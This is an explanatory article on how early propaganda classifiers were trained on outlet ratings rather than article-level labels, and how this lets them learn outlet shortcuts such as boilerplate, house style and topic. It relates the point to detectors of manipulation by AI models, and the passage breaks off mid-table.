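# Propaganda classifiers trained on outlet labels, and what they imply for detecting manipulation by AI models

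## Propaganda classifiers and the outlet ratings they were trained on

A propaganda classifier is a program that estimates from a news article's text how likely the article is to be propaganda. Researchers published several between 2017 and 2019, training them on tens of thousands of articles that nobody had read to label. They instead gave each article the rating of its outlet, meaning the newspaper, site or channel that published it. If an outlet was rated propagandistic on an outside list, every article from it in the training data was labeled propaganda.

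Labelling articles by their outlet's rating made large training sets easy to build, but left unclear whether the classifiers had learned to recognise propaganda or just a handful of outlets. The same doubt applies to newer detectors of manipulation by AI models when the label on a text records only which model wrote it.

### What counts as propaganda, and at what level

Most of this work takes its definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which published a guide to detecting propaganda in 1938. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019), in *Proppy*, quote it: propaganda is "expression of opinion or action by individuals or groups deliberately designed to influence" what other people think or do, "with reference to predetermined ends". So there has to be an attempt at influence, and it has to be on purpose. Falsehood is no part of the definition. Da San Martino, Cresci and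 colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection*, point out that propaganda can use true claims and serve good ends, and they give Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the UN as an example. (Not everyone draws the line there. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, in *Truth of Varying Shades*, the 2017 paper that started this line of classifiers, defined propaganda as news that misleads readers into believing a political or social agenda.)

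Purpose is hard for a program that sees only text to judge, since the same paragraph can come from a campaigner or from someone who sincerely believes it. The devices of propaganda, however, can be visible in the text. Clyde Miller listed seven in 1937, after the previous year's American presidential campaign: name calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues illustrate some of these with an article from the outlet Personal Liberty about Senator Joe Manchin at the 2018 State of the Union address. The headline's claim that Democrats "acted like babies" is name calling. The article also presents Manchin as one of the only Democrats to show the president respect, although pictures of the event show that he was not the only one standing. This is card stacking, the hiding of inconvenient evidence, and nobody can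 spot it from the article alone. Their system therefore looks only for propaganda that is visible in the document itself.

It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Is the outlet propagandistic?
- Is this article propagandistic?
- Does this passage use a persuasion technique, that is, a specific rhetorical device such as name calling or appeal to fear?

An outlet's rating may not fit every article it publishes. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, note that propagandistic outlets also run objective pieces, which make the outlets more credible, and that respected outlets occasionally run pieces that push an agenda. An article can also contain a loaded phrase without being propaganda, as when a football reporter calls a defeat a disgrace.

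Researchers still work on detecting propaganda in both passages and whole articles. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) deals with passages, using 1,266 articles about two events in India in which annotators labelled 3,922 spans with 20 propaganda techniques. The classifiers of 2017 to 2019 dealt with whole articles, but their training labels were ratings of outlets.

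### From text to score

A document-level classifier first turns an article into a long list of numbers called features. The simplest features are n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or characters. The phrase "the will of the people" contains the word 2-grams "the will", "will of", "of the" and "the people". The string "stupid!" contains the character 3-grams "stu", "tup", "upi", "pid" and "id!". Word n-grams mostly reflect vocabulary and topic. Character n-grams also pick up prefixes, suffixes and punctuation habits, which makes them useful for studying disputed authorship.

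Rashkin and colleagues used runs of one to three words, and Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues added character 3-grams and measures of readability, vocabulary and tone. Both groups weighted their n-grams by tf-idf, which gives an n-gram more weight if it is frequent in the article and less if it occurs in many other articles.

The features then go into a maximum entropy classifier, which for two classes is the same thing as logistic regression. Each feature $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, positive if it points towards propaganda and negative if it points away. The classifier adds everything up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

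$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $b$ is a constant that sets the starting point. An article with $z = 1$ gets a score of about 0.73, and one with $z = -2$ gets about 0.12. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. At 0.5, the program flags the first article and passes the second.

Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels on the training articles. Both groups also used L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which keeps weights from growing very large. Nothing in this procedure is specific to propaganda, so if "freedom" is common in the articles with one label and rare in the rest, it gets a large weight, whatever the reason for the difference.

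### Measuring success

Accuracy, the share of articles classified correctly, is a poor measure here because propaganda is the rarer class. If 100 of 1,000 test articles have the label "propaganda", a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore prefer precision, the share of flagged articles that have the label, and recall, the share of articles with the label that the program flags.

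Suppose the program flags 120 articles and 80 of those have the label. Precision is 80/120, or 66.7%. Recall is 80/100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 66.7 \times 80}{66.7 + 80} \approx 72.7$$

The program that never flags anything has a recall of zero, and its F1 is conventionally zero as well.

F1 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues computed F1 for the propaganda class alone in their two-class experiments, but averaged it over the classes in the four-class task (trusted news, satire, hoax, propaganda) they took from Rashkin's group. More importantly, F1 is calculated by comparing the program's output with the labels, so if the test articles have outlet labels, a high F1 means that the program agrees with the outlet ratings.

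Results also depend on how researchers separate the test articles from the training articles. In a random split, such as the standard one for the Proppy corpus, the same outlets appear in both sets. Proppy uses 70% of each outlet's articles for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. In an outlet-disjoint split, every outlet in the test set is new to the classifier. Many papers call these two setups "in-domain" and "out-of-domain". A classifier that has memorised how ten websites write can do very well on a random split, but that knowledge is of little use on an outlet-disjoint split, where Rashkin and colleagues already found a large drop in performance.

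*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) reports that language models told propagandist articles from regular ones with a test accuracy of 99.7%. How impressive that is depends on whether the training data included the same outlets, which is still worth checking whenever a new result looks spectacular.

### Distant supervision

Distant supervision is the practice of copying labels from an existing list or database, with no one reading each text. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* for a different task, extracting facts such as "Richmond is in Virginia" from text. The hand-labelled data for that task came to about 17,000 examples, while Freebase, a free online database, held 116 million facts, of which they kept 1.8 million. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences that named both things linked by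 a Freebase fact, and treated each such sentence as a possible expression of that fact.

That often works. For example, the pattern in "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" also fits Vienna and Austria. But some sentences name a city and its country and are still useless for learning how writers express location, such as "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France". Mintz and colleagues accepted such errors because they had so much data. They pooled the evidence from all the sentences about each pair and relied on logistic regression to give the unhelpful patterns little weight. The system extracted 10,000 new facts with a precision of 67.6%.

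Propaganda researchers replaced the database with a list of rated outlets and the sentence with an article. Da San Martino and colleagues call this distant supervision in their survey, citing the 2009 paper. The analogy is imperfect, though. The odd wording of the Nantes sentence is unlikely to recur with other cities, so mistakes like it tend to matter less as the data grows. But an outlet's house style and favourite topics recur across its articles, always with the same label, so adding more of its articles strengthens the link between those features and the label.

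Outlet labels were attractive mostly because they saved labor. Da San Martino and colleagues needed 395 hours of professional work to mark persuasion techniques in 451 articles. At that rate, the 51,294 articles in the Proppy corpus would have taken about 45,000 hours. Giving each article a yes-or-no verdict would be faster, but someone would still have to read them all.

Hiring cheaper annotators would not have solved the problem either. In preliminary experiments, the same group found that the average annotator could not set her own views aside and was unlikely to call a clearly propagandistic text propaganda if it agreed with her beliefs. They give no figures for this, but it pushed them towards trained professionals, who are expensive. Ratings were already available from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate whole outlets. Those ratings are also human judgements, and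 the volunteers may have political views of their own.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute, where much of this work took place, also made a more principled argument for starting with the outlet. It observed on its blog that journalists check the source first, and that knowing the outlet gives a useful prior for judging an article (QCRI, 2018). That seems right, but a classifier has to reproduce its training labels and can't revise them after reading the article, as a reader can with a prior. Da San Martino and colleagues concluded that outlet labels can still be useful for training, but that testing a system against them cannot give a fair assessment of it.

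### Proppy and Tanbih

In a short companion paper, also titled *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019) presented a public website that they believed to be the first real-time propaganda detector for online news. Every 24 hours it collected new articles (from 56 outlets, according to the longer paper), grouped them by event, removed near-duplicates and gave each remaining article a propaganda score. Visitors could pick an event and see its coverage sorted into five bins, from least to most propagandistic.

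The longer paper gives examples from coverage of the July 2018 meeting between Trump and Putin in Helsinki. Articles from Sky News and HuffPost are in the second bin, with scores of 0.282 and 0.323, and a Fox News opinion column on the aftermath is in the fifth, with a score of 0.95.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues chose a graded score over a verdict because an article may contain only pieces of propaganda. That concern is sensible, but the score does not really address it, because it measures the classifier's confidence that an article belongs with the training articles from propagandistic outlets. A score of 0.95 means that the article strongly resembles those articles, and a long, sober report with one vicious paragraph could score low. The classifier was not trained to measure how much propaganda an article contains, so a visitor who reads the five bins as amounts of propaganda misinterprets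 them.

Tanbih, a news aggregator from the same institute and its partners, took the idea to a larger scale. Zhang, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019), in *Tanbih*, describe a system that downloaded 7,000 to 10,000 articles a day and gave each a "propaganda index", the output of a classifier trained on the Proppy corpus. Five labels translated the index for readers:

| Propaganda index | Label |
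|---|---|
| below 0.2 | very unlikely |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | unlikely |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | somehow |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | likely |
| 0.8 and above | very likely |

A screenshot of Tanbih's home page shows an article from the Russian outlet Sputnik with the label "likely". Zhang and colleagues cite an F1 of 82.89 as evidence of the classifier's quality. Barrón-Cedeño's group obtained the same figure on the random split, so it measures performance on outlets that the classifier had seen in training. Tanbih drew on a growing list of feeds, and the figure doesn't show how well the classifier performs on outlets outside the training data.

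Tanbih also combined the article scores into a profile of each outlet. CNN's page, for instance, showed that it published mostly non-propagandistic articles. These profiles risk being circular, because the classifier that scored the articles was trained on ratings of outlets. To the extent that the classifier recognises outlets, the profile of an outlet from the training list partly repeats the rating it had in the training data.

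QCRI later offered the tools more widely, listing a browser extension and programming interfaces for scoring articles and sentences. Its *Tanbih Media Analysis* carries a disclaimer that its results are not absolute judgements and should not replace critical reading. The training data has also stayed in use. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, used the Proppy corpus for a detector that judges articles written by language models. They first had three expert annotators relabel a random sample of 500 articles by hand rather than trust the outlet labels.

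## How an outlet's rating becomes the label of every article

Building a corpus with outlet labels takes four steps. A rating body judges outlets, a program downloads articles from them, each article receives its outlet's rating as a label, and the researchers divide the articles into training and test sets. If $o(a)$ is the outlet that published article $a$, and $r$ gives the rating of an outlet, the label is

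$$y(a) = r(o(a))$$

Each article gets its label from its outlet's rating, regardless of its text. If an outlet rated as propaganda and a trusted outlet run the same wire story, the corpus includes the story once as propaganda and once under another label.

### Who rates the outlets

Rashkin and colleagues took their ratings from a November 2016 article in the magazine US News & World Report on fake news sites to avoid. They crawled seven unreliable sites and sorted them into satire, hoax and propaganda, as the magazine had.

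Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a standing service that rates news outlets. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), which collected MBFC ratings for 3,586 outlets, reports that MBFC's reviewers look at a minimum of 10 headlines and 5 stories per outlet before they rate its factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). MBFC also keeps a list of questionable outlets and flags some of them as propagandistic, and Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues used this flag as the propaganda label. If MBFC applies the same minimum when it assigns the flag, the labels of more than a thousand articles could be based on as few as five stories.

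NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news outlets, has more explicit rules. As *MurkySky* (2025) describes the process, a journalist checks the outlet against nine criteria and offers it a chance to respond if it fails any of them, after which senior editors review the result. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, all or nothing, and an outlet needs 60 out of 100 to pass. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the weights:

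- 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content
- 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly
- 12.5 for correcting errors
- 12.5 for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly
- 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines

The other four criteria share the remaining 25 points and concern transparency, such as disclosing who owns the site. An outlet that repeatedly publishes false content but meets every other criterion scores 78 and passes. None of the nine criteria concerns whether an outlet publishes propaganda. NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, according to its *News Reliability Ratings* page.

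Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, scores individual articles. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) explains that at least three analysts, with a mix of left, center and right views, judge each article for bias and reliability. These scores could label articles directly, but at least three people have to read each one.

### How far the raters agree

Rating bodies rank outlets in a broadly similar order, so the labels in a corpus should not depend heavily on which body the researchers copied. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 web domains, and found correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86. The Natural News, one of the two propaganda outlets in Rashkin's corpus, got the lowest possible value on the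 combined score that Lin and colleagues computed.

Turning ratings into training labels requires a cut-off, and raters agree less on which outlets pass it than on how outlets rank. Lin and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. At a cut-off of 0.6, 80% of the outlets rated by one group of fact-checkers fail, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. Part of this gap exists because the fact-checkers had mostly rated poor outlets. But scores for the same outlet can also differ widely. Common Dreams has a score of 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

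*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compares pass-or-fail verdicts on 31 Italian outlets from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates the risk of disinformation. Pratelli and Petrocchi had helped assess the outlets for GDI.

| | GDI: fail | GDI: pass |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard: fail | 4 | 0 |
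| NewsGuard: pass | 7 | 20 |

NewsGuard and GDI agree on 24 outlets, or 77.4%, which Pratelli and Petrocchi call a good degree of agreement. That seems generous, because most outlets pass under both systems and a lot of agreement would arise by chance. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. NewsGuard failed only four of the 11 outlets that GDI failed, and failing outlets are the ones that matter for a detector of bad outlets. Oddly, the raters differed over things that should be easy to look up, such as whether an outlet had published statements on its funding, ownership and editorial independence.

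*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) found closer agreement in a much larger comparison, between NewsGuard's verdicts and a list pooled from nine academic and fact-checking sources, including MBFC. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.84 on the 1,677 domains that both covered.

Disagreements on this scale can still change a study's results. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) repeated an analysis of news about the 2016 US presidential nominees, pairing each of five published lists of fake news sites with each of three lists of mainstream sites. The measured prevalence of fake news varied significantly with the choice of lists, but trends over time were moderately consistent.

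All of these comparisons concern reliability, quality or fakeness. None tests whether two rating bodies would flag the same outlets as propagandistic, which is the judgement that propaganda classifiers are trained on. The 0.84 therefore does not apply to the propaganda flag.

### TSHP-17

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues gave Rashkin's corpus the name TSHP-17, for trusted, satire, hoax, propaganda and 2017. The version they used in their experiments has 22,580 articles.

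| Class | Outlets | Articles | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | newswire text from the English Gigaword archive | 5,750 | 522 |
| Satire | The Onion, The Borowitz Report, Clickhole | 5,750 | 324 |
| Hoax | American News, DC Gazette | 5,750 | 262 |
| Propaganda | The Natural News, Activist Report | 5,330 | 1,047 |

With only two propaganda outlets, anything those two sites have in common can pass for a mark of propaganda. Rashkin and colleagues made this worse by the way they divided the corpus. To test on new outlets, they trained on The Onion, American News, the Activist Report and part of Gigaword, and kept the rest for testing. This was a sound precaution, stricter than the random splits that many later papers used, but it left one outlet each for satire, hoax and propaganda in the training set. "Is propaganda" and "comes from the Activist Report" were therefore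 the same label in every training example, and no training method could have told them apart.

The released corpus also doesn't record which outlet published each article. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues contacted its makers and tried to find the articles through search engines, but most seemed to have disappeared from the web, especially those in the propaganda and hoax classes. Other researchers therefore can't divide the articles by outlet in different ways.

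Automatic checks found that some of the entries labeled "propaganda" were only the titles of YouTube videos, such as "its like this kidyoutube" and "7/7 ripple effect 2 - traileryoutube". Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues removed 330 such entries from the training set and 80 from the development set, between 8 and 9% of the propaganda class in those two sets. An annotator would have thrown them out, but when every entry gets its outlet's label, scraping errors are labeled "propaganda" too.

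Rashkin and colleagues had noticed that "youtube" was one of the words their classifier weighted most heavily towards propaganda, and concluded that propaganda outlets often rely on video clips. The leftover titles suggest a duller explanation for at least some of that weight. (In the two examples above, "youtube" is stuck to the word before it and would count as a different word, so they can't be the whole story.)

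### QProp

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built the Proppy corpus, which they call QProp, to address these problems. They took 104 outlets that MBFC had judged and used GDELT, a database of world news, to find articles the outlets published between October 2017 and December 2018. The corpus has 51,294 articles, more than twice as many as TSHP-17, and records the outlet of each one. Of the articles, 5,737 come from 10 outlets that MBFC flags as propagandistic and 45,557 come from the other 94.

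The flagged outlets contribute very unequally:

| Outlet | Articles | Share of the propaganda class |
|---|---|---|
| freedomoutpost.com | 1,638 | 28.6% |
| frontpagemag.com | 1,259 | 21.9% |
| lewrockwell.com | 821 | 14.3% |
| shtfplan.com | 778 | 13.6% |
| vdare.com | 468 | 8.2% |
| personalliberty.com | 434 | 7.6% |
| remnantnewspaper.com | 139 | 2.4% |
| thewashingtonstandard.com | 115 | 2.0% |
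| breaking911.com | 73 | 1.3% |
| clashdaily.com | 12 | 0.2% |

Two of the ten propaganda outlets supply half of the articles in the class, and four supply 78%. The standard split keeps each outlet's share the same in training and test, so freedomoutpost.com accounts for about 330 of the 1,141 propaganda articles in the test set. A classifier that has only learned to recognize those four sites can therefore find more than three quarters of the test articles labeled propaganda.

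The other 94 outlets include some that MBFC rates as left-biased or right-biased, along with those it considers least biased. So a negative label in QProp doesn't mean that an article, or even its outlet, is neutral.

### Article length

In both corpora, the propaganda articles are much longer than the rest. They average about twice the length of the trusted articles in TSHP-17, and 1,084 tokens compared with 620 for everything else in QProp. Propagandists may simply write at greater length. *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (Baris Schlicht, Sezerer and colleagues, 2021) provides a check, because it uses MBFC to put propaganda labels on two further collections. One contains articles shared by Reddit users and includes 23 propaganda outlets. The other, NELA 2019, contains news from outlets' own feeds and includes 27.

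| Corpus | Propaganda (tokens) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| TSHP-17 | 1,047 | 522 (trusted) |
| QProp | 1,084 | 620 (all other) |
| Reddit collection | 752 | 592 (neutral) |
| NELA 2019 | 539 | 629 (neutral) |

In NELA 2019 the difference in length is reversed. Article length seems to depend on which outlets are in a corpus, and it also varies a lot within classes. In Rashkin's original collection, the two hoax outlets averaged 204 and 582 tokens per article.

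Differences in article length affect classifiers even when length isn't one of their features. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, for example, counted the words that occur exactly once in an article, a number that tends to rise with the article's length. One of the feature sets they borrowed also included the word count. A classifier that rates longer articles as more likely to be propaganda would be more accurate on QProp as a result, but less accurate on NELA 2019.

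### Why the errors do not average out

On 6 September 2018 the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a failed candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million for tricking him into appearing on a television show. The report was accurate and very similar to what highly rated outlets such as the BBC published that day. But MBFC gives the Daily Mail a "low" rating for factual reporting, so the article's label is "unreliable". *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) uses this article to show how an outlet's label can be wrong for an individual article. The paper is about unreliable news, but the labelling works the same way for propaganda.

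Labeling articles by outlet can be expected to mislabel some of them. Da San Martino and colleagues note that flagged outlets run some objective news of their own, and Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated outlets often reprint material from better ones such as the Associated Press. Errors also occur in the other direction, when a trusted outlet runs a loaded piece that is then labeled clean.

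Labeling a plain news article as propaganda because of its outlet is not always a clear error, though. Baris Schlicht and colleagues give an article from the Russian outlet RT as a sample of their propaganda class. Its headline, which reads like ordinary news, says that CNN had retracted a story about a Trump adviser and a Russian fund. But an outlet can also push an agenda by choosing which true stories to run, and RT had an obvious interest in this one. Any propaganda in that choice would show up only across many articles. The outlet label could therefore describe RT fairly and still not help a classifier learn what propaganda looks like in a text.

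Errors from outlet labels come in clusters, which makes them harder to cope with than random errors. Suppose a training set contains 250 plain court reports, 200 from a flagged outlet and 50 from trusted ones, and none of them is propaganda. If an annotator mislabels 10% of them at random, 25 labels are wrong, but the classifier can still learn from the other 225 that court reports are harmless. With outlet labels, all 200 reports from the flagged outlet are mislabeled. The classifier learns to associate words like "plaintiff" and "judge" with propaganda, because that association holds in its training labels. Collecting ten times as many reports from the same outlets gives 2,000 wrong labels out of 2,500, which is still 80%.

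So a larger corpus helps only if it adds outlets with a different mix of topics. Even then the errors remain, but they are less likely to correlate with the same words.

The test set has the same problem, so a classifier that recognises the Moore report as ordinary news is marked wrong.

### How often the labels are wrong

For *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles, each labeled for political leaning, from AllSides, a website that presents news from the left, center and right side by side. Only 1,080 articles (3.11%) leaned differently from their outlet. The researchers concluded that the assumption behind outlet labels generally holds, although many articles defy it.

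The reliability of the 3.11% figure depends on how AllSides labelled the articles. If each article gets its outlet's leaning by default and someone changes it only when it looks wrong, then 3.11% is the share of labels that someone changed. Baly and colleagues describe a rigorous process with blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis and community feedback. But the AllSides page they cite is about methods of rating media bias, and these sound like ways of assessing an outlet. It seems unlikely that anyone ran a blind survey for each of the 34,737 articles. Baly and colleagues don't say how many articles were judged separately, or whether the people judging them knew the outlet. Until someone establishes that, 3.11% is best read as a lower bound on the disagreement.

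A figure for political leaning also may not carry over to propaganda. An outlet's leaning tends to appear throughout its political coverage, whereas even a committed propaganda outlet can publish a straight report on a lawsuit. The choice of articles also differs. AllSides picks articles on contested topics to show opposing views, and Baly and colleagues note that their data doesn't include sports and technology pieces without political slant, which are common in corpora scraped from news feeds. Those are the articles for which a propaganda label would most often be wrong.

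Even if the 3.11% error rate did carry over to QProp, it could hide a serious problem, because propaganda is the small class. About 1,600 articles would be mislabeled. If all of them were ordinary news reports from flagged outlets, 28% of the propaganda class would have the wrong label. The AllSides data don't show how the errors would be distributed. Researchers need the error rate within the flagged outlets rather than an average over the whole corpus, and someone has to read a sample of those outlets' articles to get it.

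### Where outlet labels are still in use

Outlet labels are also used beyond these two corpora. The NELA collection grew from 136,000 to 1.12 million articles across its releases for 2017, 2018 and 2019, all labelled by outlet. The organisers of a 2019 competition on detecting hyperpartisan news labelled 754,000 articles in the same way. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) combined ratings from eight sources, including a Pew Research Center survey of which outlets liberals and conservatives trust, which reflects readers' attitudes more than the outlets' accuracy.

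Jose and colleagues were still using QProp in 2026. Researchers also still use outlet ratings to measure what people share on social media. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) labels the reliability of posts using NewsGuard's ratings of the sites they link to, and *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* uses ratings of linked domains to compare posts on seven platforms.

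Cut-offs vary in this work too. MurkySky, a tool for tracking news on the social network Bluesky, counts every outlet with a NewsGuard score below 60 as unreliable. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) also uses NewsGuard scores, but it counts outlets as low-credibility only if they score 30 or less, and as mainstream if they score above 60. An outlet with a score of 45 is therefore unreliable according to MurkySky but belongs to neither class in the 2025 paper.

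Outlet ratings are better suited to measuring how often people link to low-rated outlets than to training classifiers. A researcher who reports the share of links that went to such outlets is making a claim about outlets, and the claim holds even if one of the links is to an accurate Daily Mail report. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which scores tweets by the sites they link to, acknowledges that NewsGuard scores measure an outlet's credibility under NewsGuard's rules, not the accuracy of individual articles. But a classifier trained on such scores labels individual articles, and readers will take each label as a judgement of the article itself.

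## Why the classifier can succeed by recognising the outlet

A classifier that can tell the outlets apart can reproduce outlet labels perfectly, whereas persuasion techniques predict those labels less accurately. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the training label without being what the label stands for. In a corpus with outlet labels, anything that identifies the outlet can be a shortcut.

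### The derivation

The label of article $a$ is $r(o(a))$, the rating of its outlet. Suppose the text contains a feature $m(a)$ that gives the outlet away, such as a line that the site prints under every article. Then some function $g$ recovers the outlet from the feature, and

$$y(a) = r(o(a)) = r(g(m(a)))$$

A rule that uses only $m$ therefore matches every label. It only has to separate the flagged outlets from the rest, without identifying the specific outlet.

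Now take a persuasion technique that appears in a share $p$ of the articles from flagged outlets and a smaller share $q$ of the others. If the two groups are the same size, a rule that flags every article with the technique has an accuracy of

$$\frac{p + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

A classifier that looks for one propaganda technique can match the outlet labels with 100% accuracy only if every article from the flagged outlets uses that technique and no other article does. Combining several techniques can give higher accuracy than using any one of them, but still not 100%, because some articles from flagged outlets use no propaganda technique.

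### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has two outlets with 500 articles each. The flagged outlet uses loaded language, meaning emotionally charged wording, in 60% of its articles, and the unflagged one in 20%. The flagged outlet also prints the same footer under everything it publishes. Compare a rule that flags every article with the footer and a rule that flags every article with loaded language. (For simplicity, assume that the second rule always spots loaded language and never sees it where there is none.)

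The footer rule matches the outlet label on all 1,000 articles. The loaded-language rule matches it on 700: the flagged outlet's 300 loaded articles and the other outlet's 400 plain ones.

If someone reads the articles and labels each one by whether it contains loaded language, the scores reverse. The loaded-language rule is right every time, while the footer rule scores 70% because it wrongly flags 200 plain articles and misses 100 loaded ones.

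Suppose both rules are then applied to two new outlets, one flagged and one not, which use loaded language at the same rates as before but have no footer. The footer rule flags nothing, so it is right about the unflagged outlet and wrong about the flagged one. Its accuracy is 50%, while the loaded-language rule's stays at 70%.

| | Outlet labels, original outlets | True presence of loaded language | Outlet labels, new outlets |
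|---|---|---|---|
| Footer rule | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Loaded-language rule | 70% | 100% | 70% |

A researcher who compared the two rules on a random split would choose the footer rule. On new outlets, that rule could even do worse than 50%. If the new unflagged outlet used the same website template, including the footer, the rule would be wrong about every article.

Logistic regression minimises log loss, the average of $-\ln(\text{probability given to the correct label})$, rather than the number of errors, but the outcome is much the same. A classifier that gives every article a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. One that uses only loaded language does best by giving a probability of 0.75 to articles that contain it (300 of those 400 are from the flagged outlet) and 0.33 to the rest, which lowers the loss to 0.607. One that uses the footer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.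 Loaded language then adds no information, because every article with the footer has the label "propaganda" whether its language is loaded or not. The L2 penalty on large weights changes this slightly. Spreading the weight over several features reduces the penalty, so loaded language would keep some weight, though much less than the footer.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) makes the same argument in general terms for fake news detection. Each article consists of content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", which is its publisher's style and formatting. If the two classes come from different publishers, the signature is strongly tied to the label, and minimising training error does not favour the content over the signature. By this argument, neither a bigger model nor more data of the same kind would help.

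Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) show in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a model's use of a feature depends on both its predictivity (how well it predicts the label) and its availability (how easily the model can extract it from the input). Models can over-rely on an easily extracted feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. The footer predicts the label perfectly and is also easy to extract, because it is a fixed string of words that n-grams capture directly. Loaded language is harder to extract because it takes many forms and often depends on context.

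Better labels alone might not solve the problem. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which one feature always matched the label and a shortcut matched it only 90% of the time, but with values ten times as large. A linear model was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features, nearly all of them noise. It fitted the training data perfectly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut usually matched the wrong label. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and noise for the exceptions.

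This setup is artificial and its shortcut is deliberately prominent, but it suggests that a classifier trained on article labels could also rely on the outlet if the outlet correlates with those labels. Outlet labels are the harder case because the shortcut is the better predictor for them, so even an ideal learner would use it.

### Boilerplate, house style, topic and vocabulary

Boilerplate is text that a site repeats whatever the story, such as footers, bylines, donation requests and agency tags. ISOT, a widely used corpus of about 45,000 articles, is an extreme case because all its real news comes from Reuters and all its fake news from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier could therefore be 99.6% accurate just by calling every article with the tag real and every other article fake.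 *FakeSwarm* (2023), which describes a fake news detector, also reports that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and its detector was trained with the source information removed.

Boilerplate is the easiest shortcut to remove, but removing it may have little effect. When Verma deleted the agency's name and the duplicate articles from ISOT, the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 99.35 to 98.14.

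Much of what remained was house style, the writing and formatting habits that an outlet applies to every subject. The words that pointed most strongly to real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are wire-service conventions. Those that pointed to fake news included "video", "featured image" and "getty", which come from the way websites embed clips and credit photographs. No short list of words accounted for the result. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, F1 was still 92.63, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 93.34 with all words in place. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on misinformation detection, likewise points out that style is hard to strip from a numerical representation of a text, and that it's difficult to measure how much voice, house style and source affect a classifier. (ISOT probably exaggerates the problem, though, since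 one agency's habits can stand for the whole class of real news.)

A classifier can use topic as a shortcut when outlets with different labels cover different subjects. The same can happen when articles are labelled individually, as in FakeNewsNet, a collection that takes its labels from fact-checking sites. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on its titles alone, and "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" were among the five strongest predictors of unreliable news. They attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities. This simple model was about 78% accurate, and BERT, a large pretrained language model that also read the articles, reached only 81%.

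Verma trained classifiers on political news and some general news, then tested them on other subject categories. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 99.95 to 94.75 for the best linear model. DistilBERT, a much larger neural model, did better than the linear model on a random split but lost 12.9 points when the topics changed. The subject categories also partly reflect different publications, so topic may not explain the whole loss. But the result fits the claim that a more powerful model can simply be better at exploiting a shortcut.

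Vocabulary, meaning the words an outlet prefers for things that any outlet might cover, is the hardest kind of outlet cue to deal with. One site writes "estate tax" and another "death tax". The second phrase is loaded language, so a classifier that gives it a large weight may have found a real persuasion technique or just one editor's habit, and the weight would look the same either way. The only way to tell is to check whether the phrase also goes with propaganda at other outlets.

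### What Rashkin's classifier weighted most

Rashkin and colleagues looked at the 50 n-grams with the highest weights for each of their four classes. Their examples include all four kinds of shortcut and a few words that could be signs of propaganda.

| N-grams | Class they point to | Most likely explanation |
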